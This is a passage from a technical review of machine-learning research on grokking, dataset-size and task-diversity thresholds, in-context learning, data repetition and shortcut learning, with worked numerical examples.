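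Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking outside neural networks, in linear regression and other statistical models. They could also induce it on arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant input dimensions. Prieto and colleagues instead made memorizing harder by replacing the usual input, which has a separate position for each number, with a random code of 14 binary digits per number. Accuracy on training and test cases then rose together. Both results suggest that the delay before test accuracy rises depends heavily on how easy the data is to memorize.

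### What determines the delay, and what determines the outcome

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how long a network takes to generalize with which solution it eventually reaches, which can have different causes.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the weight norm fixed throughout training on modular addition. When the norm was free to change, their networks grokked once it had fallen to a particular value. Networks with norms fixed within 15% of that value also grokked, but the training time needed grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the norm divided by that value, so a 10% higher norm roughly doubled the time. The norm therefore affected when these networks generalized, but they could generalize without reaching one particular norm. This is compatible with the efficiency theory, because a network with a fixed norm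 can still lower its loss by moving weight to a more efficient circuit. Truong and colleagues did not test this directly, because they did not manipulate the circuits.

Speed can also determine whether there is any delay at all. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on modular division. They measured how long each size took to learn the rule, and how long it took to memorize an equally large table of random answers. The time to memorize followed

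passes through the data ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f),

where f is the fraction of the network's storage capacity that the table would fill. If the table fills 10% of the capacity, memorizing takes about 37 passes, and if it fills half, about 3,100. Small networks learned the rule first and generalized without any delay, even when they had enough room to store the table. Larger ones memorized first and then grokked. The switch occurred near the size at which the two times were equal, though not exactly there.

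Their formulas also predicted that for moduli above about 168, networks of any size would fail to grok consistently because they would learn the rule before they could memorize the table. For moduli 197 and 199, no network size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. Speed of learning therefore determines whether a network memorizes before it learns the rule, much as it determined which strategy came first in Ku and colleagues' experiments, while the critical dataset size concerns which solution the network keeps.

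The efficiency theory still has the best evidence on that question, because it predicted ungrokking, in which a network loses the rule when its training set shrinks, before anyone had reported it. The accounts based on lazy training and rounding errors explain the delay well, but they don't offer an obvious reason for ungrokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, still presents the theory as an explanation with confirmed predictions.

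Efficiency under weight decay doesn't fully explain what networks keep, though. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that grokked and then, after extremely long training, lost their ability to generalize. They were trained without weight decay and on the same data throughout, so that efficiency can't be the cause.

The accounts may each be right about different cases. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a simple model that groks without weight decay, and warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) concludes that no unified explanation exists yet.

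### Do language models have a critical dataset size?

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for a threshold in dataset size for small transformers that classified film reviews and Yelp reviews. To produce grokking, they made the starting weights ten times their usual size. Accuracy on new film reviews then stayed at chance (50%) for about 350,000 updates before jumping to 87%. Dataset size had a much more gradual effect than in arithmetic tasks. On Yelp reviews, cutting the training data by 90% reduced accuracy by only about 5%. Larger models needed more data to generalize well.

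These results are weak evidence for a critical size in Varma and colleagues' sense, because Zhu and colleagues define the threshold as the smallest dataset that gives a chosen test accuracy and did not compare the efficiency of two circuits. The inflated starting weights are another reason for caution, since *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that grokking outside algorithmic tasks is generally an artifact of this technique.

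*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) studies memorization more directly and suggests that the shift toward general patterns depends on storage capacity. Transformers trained on random sequences, which contain nothing to generalize from, could store about 3.6 bits per weight. Models trained on real text memorized more as the datasets grew, until they reached capacity. Beyond that point, they memorized less about individual passages and learned more general patterns.

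Morris and colleagues call this change grokking, but they see it when comparing models trained on different amounts of text, rather than as a delay within one training run. Their threshold is the model's storage limit, beyond which it can't memorize everything. This differs from the critical dataset size, where a network could still memorize all its data but would need weights as large as those needed for the rule.

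If the estimate holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of such a model trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. Text can be compressed, but not nearly enough to fit. Large language models therefore can't memorize all of their training data, although they can still memorize passages that appear often.

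Neither study locates a point where memorizing and a general algorithm are equally efficient in a language model, and there may be more than one. Varma and colleagues expect realistic models to contain many circuits for skills such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, each with its own speed and efficiency. Each skill could then have its own threshold, and the overall change would look gradual, as it did for the reviews.

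### More examples of one rule

The arithmetic experiments support the claim that, when one exact rule covers every case, adding different examples increases the weight a network needs to memorize them but not the weight it needs to apply the rule. Repeating the same examples wouldn't have this effect, because a network that has stored an answer doesn't need more weight to give it again. The experiments did not vary how long the rule stayed the same, and the number of different tasks needed is a separate question.

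They also used tasks with no tempting shortcut, and a shortcut changes the calculation. Suppose the rule still costs 300 and each memorized case 0.2, but a shortcut that costs 50 is right in 99% of training cases. The network can use the shortcut and memorize the exceptions for a total of

50 + 0.2 × 0.01 × D.

With 10,000 examples, the total for the shortcut is only 70, and it doesn't reach the rule's 300 until there are 125,000. If the shortcut fails in 10% of cases, it reaches 300 with 12,500 examples. If it never fails in training, its total stays at 50, below the rule's, however large the dataset is.

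## How many different tasks does it take?

The arithmetic networks in the previous section had only one rule to learn. When the training data contains many rules, a network can memorize the rules themselves, as He and colleagues found with modular arithmetic. To detect this, researchers test the network on whole tasks left out of training.

### Two ideal predictors

In the standard experiment, a researcher draws K tasks at random from a large source and trains a transformer only on those tasks. Each training sequence contains fresh examples of one task, so the number of tasks is limited but the number of examples is not. The researcher then freezes the weights and tests the network on new tasks from the same source.

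Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear regression. Each task is a list w of eight numbers. Each example is a list x of eight random numbers with a target

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise,

where the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. A sequence contains 16 examples, and the network predicts each target from the examples before it. It has to infer w in context.

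Linear regression is convenient because the best possible strategies have exact formulas. The *memorizing predictor* assumes that the task is one of the K training tasks. It estimates w as a weighted average of them, giving task i a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors that task i makes on the examples so far) / 2σ²).

The *generalizing predictor* assumes that the task could be any task from the source. Since the source here is a normal distribution, the best estimate is a standard method called ridge regression. When w is a single number, the formula is

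estimate of w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x² + σ²).

To see the difference, suppose w is a single number and training used only two tasks, w = 0.5 and w = 2. Every x is 1 and the noise happens to be zero, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The table gives each predictor's estimate.

| Examples seen | New task (w = 1), memorizing | New task (w = 1), generalizing | Familiar task (w = 2), memorizing | Familiar task (w = 2), generalizing |
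| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.98 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

On the new task, the memorizing predictor gets worse as it sees more examples, because it puts more weight on the nearest familiar task. On the familiar task, its predictions are almost exactly right after one example. The memorizing predictor therefore has the lowest possible training loss for any finite K, and a network that minimized its training loss perfectly would never learn ridge regression.

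### The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found

With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like the memorizing predictor, performing nearly optimally on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they behaved more like ridge regression, and with enough, they matched it on new tasks, though their training loss was higher than the memorizing predictor's would have been.

To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues trained their main network for longer without adding tasks, doubling and quadrupling the 128 million sequences of a standard run. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra sequences moved the network away from ridge regression. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect reversed, and extra sequences moved the network closer. They called this point the *task diversity threshold*. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096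 tasks, which did not change when they trained the network four times as long.

So below the threshold, collecting more data about the same tasks makes a network worse at new ones.

Raventós and colleagues had good evidence that 32,768 tasks do not cover the space so densely that every new task has a close neighbor among them. The number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the length of w, but the threshold only roughly doubled each time they doubled the length, from about 2¹⁴ tasks at length 8 to 2¹⁶ at length 32. The networks also did better on new tasks than a memorizing predictor that blurred each stored task by the best possible amount.

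Weight decay lowered the threshold but also hurt performance. Adding layers or widening them raised the threshold in the smaller network. Both effects make sense if the threshold depends on how easily a network can store its tasks.

The variety of tasks matters as well as their number, since a million tasks could all be alike. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats regression tasks as points on a sphere and takes the training tasks from a cap around one pole. Networks could solve tasks near the opposite pole, unlike any they had trained on, but only when the cap extended at least about 120° from its center. This angle hardly depended on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, a 120° cap covers three-quarters of the sphere.

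### Trading loss against complexity

Why would training settle on a predictor with a higher training loss? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a balance between how well a strategy fits the data and how complicated it is. They model a network's output as a mixture of the two predictors. The memorizing predictor's share is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

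η = γN^(1−α) × (L_gen − L_mem) − log 2 × (C_mem^β − C_gen^β).

N is the number of training updates, and L_gen and L_mem are the average losses of the two predictors on the training tasks. C_gen and C_mem are the predictors' complexities, each estimated as the size of the smallest compressed file that holds the predictor's code and any data it needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks. When η is zero, the two predictors have equal weight in the mixture.

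The file for the memorizing predictor has to include all K tasks, so C_mem grows with K while C_gen stays the same. Early in training N is small, the complexity term dominates, and the network generalizes. The loss term grows with N, and because the memorizing predictor nearly always fits the training tasks better, it eventually takes over. Setting η to zero gives the time of the changeover:

N* = [log 2 × (C_mem^β − C_gen^β) / (γ(L_gen − L_mem))]^(1/(1−α)).

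More tasks delay the changeover because they make the memorizing predictor more complex and shrink its advantage in loss. The advantage shrinks because a longer list of tasks more closely resembles the source it came from. If α is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the exponent is 2. Then if adding tasks doubles the difference in complexity and halves the difference in loss, the changeover takes (2 × 2)² = 16 times as long.

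The formula has only three adjustable constants but fits the data well. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on linear regression, on guessing the mix of balls in an urn, and on a classification task. They fitted the constants to four fifths of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and the predictions also held for the remaining fifth. In regression, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs. Wider networks memorized more, and the formula captured this through a fitted complexity penalty that fell with width.

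The formula's measure of complexity is its weakest part. A short computer program isn't necessarily easy for a transformer to carry out, and in three of the classification settings Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the size of the generalizing program by five to get a good fit. Networks trained with a constant step size also tended to stop short of full memorization, which the formula doesn't predict.

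Wurgaft and colleagues' results challenge the claim by Raventós and colleagues that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues relied only on the distance to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured the distance to the memorizing predictor, and found that some networks approached both during training but approached the memorizing predictor faster. They expect these networks to turn away from ridge regression if training lasts long enough.

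This is a fair criticism of the measurement, but it doesn't settle what happens in the long run. Their examples used 256 and 512 tasks, far fewer than either threshold in the earlier study, and had less noise and different networks. Training also stopped after 100,000 updates, before the predicted turn.

### A race and a storage limit

The experiments on Markov chains by Gibson and colleagues help to reconcile the two accounts. As described earlier, they trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K random chains and found two thresholds. The networks moved between four strategies:

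| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **General** | Predicts each state in proportion to its frequency in the sequence | Counts the transitions in the sequence |
| **Memorizing** | Picks a stored chain by its frequencies | Picks a stored chain by its transitions |

Every network started by predicting from frequencies. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then chose among memorized chains, at first by frequency and then gradually by transitions. Networks trained on more than that switched abruptly to counting transitions, which works for any chain. If they were trained on fewer than about 7,000 chains, they later switched to using memorized ones.

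The threshold of 94 chains depends on how quickly a network learns to count transitions compared with how quickly it memorizes. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains with different starting weights. Some learned to count transitions fairly soon and the rest never did, with few cases in between. The researchers' explanation is that whichever circuit predicts better at first, counting or memorizing, gains more influence over the output, so it receives larger corrections during training and the other receives smaller ones. When they slowed learning in the part of the network that counting depends on, the threshold roughly doubled. The network's design stayed the same, so only the timing can explain the shift. When they instead sped up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose tenfold.

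The threshold at 7,000 appears to be a storage limit. To use a stored chain, the network averages information about neighboring states across the sequence into a summary that identifies the chain, and its last layers turn the summary into that chain's probabilities. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this by inserting the summary from one chain's sequence while the network read another's, which made it predict using the first chain's probabilities. When they removed one hidden layer from the summary decoder in a simplified version of the circuit, the number of chains at which memorizing stopped being worthwhile fell by a factor of ten.

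As K approaches 7,000, the general algorithm lasts longer, following the inverse-square pattern described earlier. With 6,400 chains, it lasts about 100 times as long as with 1,000. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation from this pattern. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks had memorized, gives about 5,000.

Researchers who train for a fixed time will see a general algorithm whenever this period is longer than their training run. If they stop early, the threshold they observe will be near 94 tasks, and if they train for longer, it will rise toward 7,000. Some earlier studies described the change as a race and others as a limit on capacity, and both could have been right about the conditions they tested.

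The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found behaves more like the storage limit, since it didn't change with longer training and was higher in a larger network. Wurgaft and colleagues found steeply growing delays, as one would expect when approaching such a limit. Beyond the limit, the memorizing predictor still eventually dominates in their formula as long as its loss is even slightly lower, whereas Gibson and colleagues suspect that it never does, because the network can't build it. An experiment of finite length can't distinguish a very long delay from an infinite one, and the distinction matters little for most practical purposes.

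These numbers don't apply directly to other systems. The same kind of change took 94 chains in one experiment and over 16,000 regression tasks in another, and nobody has a good way to count the tasks in a body of text.

### Why in-context learning can fade

*Transience* is the replacement of one strategy by another during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* showed it most clearly, using handwritten characters. Each character kept the same label throughout training, and each input included three labeled images of the character to be identified, so either in-context or in-weights learning was enough to identify it.

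Chan and colleagues found that such data strongly encourages in-context learning, but they stopped training after 500,000 updates. The new study ran for up to 50 million. In-context accuracy rose, peaked and then declined as the networks came to rely on their weights. The training loss kept falling, so anyone watching only the loss would have missed the decline.

With the total fixed at 256,000 images, training on 12,800 characters with 20 images each gave in-context learning a higher peak and a slower decline than training on 1,600 characters with 160 images each. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed both the peak and the decline, but an extreme imbalance prevented in-context learning from appearing.

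This is the reverse of grokking, in which a general solution replaces a memorized one. The direction seems to depend on which solution the network learns sooner and which has the lower total loss in the end.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside smaller networks and found that a hybrid strategy took over. The networks had stored which label went with each character, but they could produce a label only if it appeared somewhere in the input. They chose the right label 98.7% of the time when it was attached to a different character, but did little better than chance when it was missing.

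Both strategies used the same second layer, which finds a label in the input and copies it to the output. Only the first layer's role changed. During in-context learning, the first layer linked each label to the image just before that label. Later it stopped doing this and probably linked each label to a stored representation of the character the label usually goes with.

Singh and colleagues trained networks on data in which the labels changed with every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work. These networks got stuck for a long time, but they learned quickly when the researchers gave them a finished second layer from a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. Because of this shared layer, in-context learning was easier to acquire when memorizing was also possible. This fits the earlier point about changing conditions, that very high variability can favor a general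 solution and still make it hard to find.

The researchers also made in-context learning persist for the rest of training, in both small and larger networks, by including an identical drawing of the character in the input. In the original data, in-context learning was at a disadvantage because it required matching two different drawings of the same character, which is harder than matching a character to a label that never changes.

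*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) likewise reports that in-context learning hadn't fully disappeared after millions of updates on a noise-free task that either strategy could solve completely. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives the same result when L_gen equals L_mem. The loss term is then zero however long training lasts, so nothing in the formula favors the more complex strategy.

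### When repeating examples helps

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found that networks can do better when they see some examples more than once, which is surprising if variety favors general algorithms. They trained transformers to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. Every network saw 600 million examples, but the number of distinct ones varied.

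| Distinct examples | Average accuracy | Networks that reached 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| New examples throughout | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

A network that always answers 0 scores about 3%, so the networks trained on new examples throughout had learned nothing. Those trained on 10 million or fewer distinct examples overfit. Only the networks in between, which saw each example 12 or 24 times on average, had a reasonable chance of learning the rule.

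Repeating a small part of the data can be enough. In another task, Charton and Kempe trained networks to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, then counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 the networks got right. With 100 million distinct examples, the networks averaged 27. When 50,000 of those examples made up a quarter of the training, so that each appeared about 3,000 times, the average rose to 69. The researchers picked the 50,000 at random, and choosing them more carefully brought little or no improvement.

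Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Less Data, Faster Training* that the small size of a dataset, rather than the repetition of its examples, speeds up training. They trained networks to find the product of six hidden inputs out of 20, where each input is +1 or −1. They used the whole dataset in every update, so every example appeared equally often whatever the dataset's size. Training on 16,384 examples still took fewer updates, about 1,500 compared with over 2,000 for the full set of about a million. Each update on the full set also involves 64 times as many examples, so training on it needed more than 85 times as much computation.

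Their explanation is that a small sample has accidental imbalances, which make the weights in a network's later layer grow faster. Larger weights there speed up learning in the earlier layer, where the network has to find the relevant inputs. In support of this, a small set with random labels sped up learning about as much as one with correct labels, so the examples don't need to contain information about the task. Adjusting each layer's starting weights or step sizes also removed much of the difference between small and large sets.

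Repetition can also help when fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on worked solutions to problems. It averaged 39% on tests of mathematics and science after 32 passes through 1,600 solutions, and 17% after one pass through 51,200. This is weak evidence about general algorithms, because much of the gain may come from learning to complete a solution in the expected form. The models that made one pass finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes, and solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well for training as correct ones. A smaller model peaked at eight passes and then got much worse.

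Other experiments found that repetition did harm. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) analyzes a simple regression model in which repeated examples make up 10% of the training. Repetition raised the loss on new data, most when the repeated set was of intermediate size. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated mathematical text was nearly as useful as new mathematical text, but heavily repeated Wikipedia text was much less useful than new text. One possible reason is that an encyclopedia contains many separate facts, which a model can't work out from those it has already seen.

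The type of network also matters. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) compares training on a million fresh regression sequences with training on 100,000 sequences used ten times each. Repetition made little difference to an ordinary transformer, which predicts from left to right. But with tasks of length 20, it kept one diffusion model, which fills in blanks, from ever learning the general rule.

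The results on repetition are compatible with the task diversity threshold, because Charton and Kempe varied the number of examples of one rule, not the number of rules. But they are evidence against the idea that more variety always helps. A small dataset can help a network find a general algorithm, but below the critical size, memorizing becomes the better solution. Liu and colleagues got around this conflict by starting with a small subset of the data, so that the network learned quickly, and then enlarging it until memorizing was no longer the better solution. This worked for modular addition and for in-context linear regression, where each new sequence also adds a new task.

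## How many counterexamples does it take to break a shortcut?

A shortcut can survive any amount of variety in the training data if no example contradicts it, as ordinary addition did on sums of small numbers. Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels using photos in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Even if the breeds, poses and camera angles vary widely, a network that confidently classifies by background will have a training loss close to zero, so gradient descent has almost nothing left to correct. A photo of a cow on sand would produce a large error. If a distinguishing case like this appears in training, it is a *counterexample* to the shortcut. A rare level can play the same role in reinforcement learning.

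Both the number of different counterexamples and their fraction of the data matter. The number determines how much a network has to memorize if it keeps the shortcut, and the fraction determines how strongly the average loss pushes it toward the rule. Fifty photographs of cows on sand are 10% of a dataset of 500 but only 0.1% of a dataset of 50,000.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a cue's *predictivity*, which is how often the cue alone gives the right label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A network can rely on a highly available cue more than its predictivity justifies.

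To vary the two separately, Hermann and colleagues built datasets in which two hidden numbers each predicted the label. The core number was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut number was right at most that often. They mixed both into an input of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by amplifying its contribution. Since neither number always predicted the label correctly, even the best possible classifier would use both to some extent. They therefore defined shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it.

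When the cues were equally predictive, networks favored the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favored it even if it was less predictive. Linear models, which only compute weighted sums of their inputs, showed little bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it. The bias also grew with network depth when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core cue. A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks showed the same difference between linear and nonlinear networks, though it relied on several approximations.

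Hermann and colleagues then turned the two numbers into the colors of a circle and a square. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the color of the larger shape, even when it was the less predictive cue. This may help explain why image networks often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of the picture than the object.

Linear networks can still depend heavily on a shortcut if it is common in the training data. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyzed data that falls into clusters. In the simplest case, the weight that a fully trained linear network gives to a cluster's feature is

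weight = πd / (v + πd²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, d is the distance of its center from zero, and v is the average spread within clusters. With d = 1 and v = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. If the spread is almost zero, both weights are close to 1. Rare cases therefore lose influence mainly when the data is noisy.

These weights minimize the average training error, so little of this reliance would count as bias under Hermann and colleagues' measure. Lim and colleagues also found that the imbalance can persist when training limits the network's confidence, one proposed remedy for shortcuts.

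### A threshold in the correlation

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) tested how rare counterexamples can be before a network has trouble learning the rule. The inputs were lists of +1s and −1s. In one task, the label was the product of ten entries, and the shortcut was the product of four others, which is much easier to learn because it has fewer factors. The researchers varied how often the shortcut agreed with the label and measured how long a two-layer network took to learn the rule.

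The correlation had little effect on training time until the shortcut was right about 80% of the time, or about 90% for products, after which training time rose steeply. The networks eventually learned the rule perfectly even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. A shortcut nearly as complicated as the rule also slowed learning considerably.

Qiu and colleagues derived a formula that explains part of the slowdown. Let m be the fraction of counterexamples. A network that uses only the shortcut minimizes its loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 1 − m. Its remaining error is m on an ordinary case and 1 − m on a counterexample. Multiplying each error by how common the case is gives (1 − m)m for ordinary cases and m(1 − m) for counterexamples, or 2m(1 − m) in total. If the shortcut were unrelated to the label, m would be ½ and the total would also be ½. The signal for learning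 the rule is therefore

4m(1 − m)

times as strong as it would be without the correlation.

| Fraction of counterexamples | Relative signal for the rule |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 |

Reducing the share of counterexamples from 50% to 20% cuts the signal by about a third, while reducing it from 10% to 1% cuts the signal by a factor of nine. A smooth formula can therefore produce what looks like a threshold. The formula applies only after the network has learned the shortcut and before it has made much progress on the rule.

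Whether the network learns the shortcut first also depends on the fraction. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive the condition

(strength of shortcut) × (1 − 2m) > strength of rule.

A shortcut five times as strong as the rule is learned first if counterexamples make up less than 40% of the data. For a shortcut only 1.25 times as strong, the threshold is 10%. Strength is an unspecified number in the theory, so the condition is hard to apply to a real dataset in advance.

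The success at 99% depended on a steady supply of new data. Qiu and colleagues generated 10,000 fresh examples in each round of training, so even when only 1% were counterexamples, the network saw about 100 new ones per round and could not succeed by memorizing old ones. When the researchers used fixed datasets of tens of thousands of examples, networks trained on strong correlations ended up performing worse.

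In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a task where each input is a list of d numbers. The label depends on whether two of the numbers have the same sign, and a third number is the shortcut. Counterexamples were extremely rare, with their fraction shrinking faster than 1/log d as d grew. The paper proves that after enough training to learn the rule if there were no shortcut, the network gets almost every ordinary case right and almost every counterexample wrong.

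The shortcut grows first because a single input gives gradient descent a much larger initial signal than a relationship between two inputs does. Once the shortcut has grown, the network is right on nearly every example and makes only small corrections, which suppresses the rule. With a larger fraction of counterexamples, the shortcut becomes overconfident, the resulting errors on counterexamples shrink it, and the rule can grow. In simulations with 100 inputs, several neurons learned the rule after about 500 updates.

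LaBonte and Muthukumar also studied a simplified model with one neuron, in which the rule grows at a rate of 2m(1 − m) × log((1 − m)/m). The rate is about 0.40 when m is 10% and 0.09 when it is 1%, a slowdown of a little over fourfold, compared with ninefold in the formula above. The theories agree on the direction of the effect but not its size. The proof also covers only a limited training time, so it doesn't show that the network would never learn the rule.

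Learning the rule doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut. In both studies, separate groups of neurons implemented the rule and the shortcut, and the shortcut's neurons remained after the rule emerged. Qiu and colleagues found that the shortcut faded when it was right only about 60% of the time, but persisted when it correlated strongly with the right answer.

### Keeping the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions

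With a fixed dataset, a network also has the option, mentioned earlier, of keeping the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) gave an early account of this solution. One of the datasets was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women. The networks had to recognize blond hair, and the researchers gave rare groups such as blond men extra weight in the loss. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of new photographs in the group where it did worst. Much wider networks made no errors in training but misclassified more than 60% of new photographs in their worst group, despite better average accuracy.

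In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a cue that always matched the label and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and five times as large. The model first learned the shortcut, then switched to the cue to get the counterexamples right. When the researchers added different random numbers to each input, the model used them to memorize individual counterexamples and kept the shortcut. The shortcut and its correlation with the label were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the opportunity to memorize.

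A small part of a network can memorize counterexamples. According to *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), a few neurons strongly affect accuracy on the training counterexamples but barely affect it on ordinary cases.

The number of counterexamples matters as well as their fraction, as we can see by comparing how much weight each solution needs, as for modular addition. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a shortcut needs 5 units of weight, each memorized exception needs 1, and the general rule needs 40. The shortcut plus n exceptions needs 5 + n units, so with more than 35 distinct exceptions, the general rule needs less weight, whatever their share of the data.

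| Training examples | Fraction of counterexamples | Distinct counterexamples | Cost of shortcut plus exceptions | Cheaper solution | Relative signal for the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 25 | Shortcut | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 15 | Shortcut | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 105 | Rule | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 105 | Rule | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 10% (copies of 20 cases) | 20 | 25 | Shortcut | 0.36 |

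Two of the rows have 100 distinct counterexamples, and in both, the rule is simpler than memorizing them. But the signal for learning the rule is about 90 times weaker when the counterexamples are spread among 100,000 examples. In the last row, copying 20 counterexamples until they fill a tenth of the data gives a strong signal at first, but the simplest response is to memorize the 20 cases.

The training signal from counterexamples also fades as the network memorizes them. A network that has stored 100 exceptions makes almost no errors, so something else, such as weight decay, has to move it to the simpler rule. The number of counterexamples therefore shows which solution is simpler, but not whether training will find it.

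The calculation assumes that the counterexamples share no feature the network could use. If every cow on sand stood next to a fence, the network could learn to treat fences as a sign of cows, which might be much simpler than memorizing a list of exceptions. Varied counterexamples are harder to fit with a second shortcut.

### When the fraction decides

The calculation also assumes that the rule has no exceptions. Suppose the animal is too blurred to recognize in 2% of the photographs, while the background is always clear. A network that uses the animal then has to memorize those photographs. With 10,000 photographs and 1% counterexamples, the rule takes 40 + 200 = 240 units and the shortcut takes 5 + 100 = 105. Doubling the data raises the totals to 440 and 205. More data of the same kind never brings the rule's total below the shortcut's, because the list of blurred animals grows faster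 than the list of counterexamples. In a large, noisy dataset, the outcome therefore depends on the fraction of counterexamples, rather than on their number as it does when the rule is exact.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that, in this noisy case, the squared weight needed to keep the shortcut grows with the number of counterexamples, while the squared weight needed to rely on the rule alone grows with the whole dataset. Under their conditions, which include fewer than one counterexample in 2,000, a large enough model misclassifies at least two-thirds of the group it does worst on. This is consistent with the view that enough data favors an exact rule, as in modular addition, because the rule there fits every example without error.

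Noise also complicates the effect of penalties on large weights. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studied linear models that predict a number from a core feature and a correlated shortcut. With enough data and no penalty, the models hardly relied on the shortcut, but a penalty on squared weights made them use it.

A small example, also original to this report, shows why. Suppose the target equals the core feature exactly, the shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and both features have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the shortcut. If training adds 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error, the best weights become about 0.73 and 0.23. Splitting the weight between the two correlated features makes the predictions slightly worse but lowers the sum of the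 squared weights from 1 to about 0.58.

Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty that gives the lowest loss on ordinary test data lies in a range where reliance on the shortcut is positive and still increases with the penalty. An engineer who tunes the penalty for the best test score will therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the shortcut. They also showed that making a certain kind of model larger acts like changing the strength of the penalty. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, a stronger penalty helped large models on their worst group, because it made memorizing exceptions harder. Whether such a penalty helps depends on whether it penalizes the rule or the list of exceptions more.

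### Reweighting and balancing

The simplest way to strengthen the signal from counterexamples is *reweighting*, which multiplies their loss. If counterexamples make up 1% of the data, giving each one 99 times the weight of an ordinary case raises their effective fraction to 50%, but the number of distinct counterexamples stays the same.

Giving counterexamples extra weight works in a model too small to memorize them, because it can't reduce the larger loss without using the rule. A large network may just memorize them sooner. Sagawa and colleagues point out that for linear classifiers that can fit every training example, long training without a weight penalty leads to the same solution regardless of how the examples are weighted.

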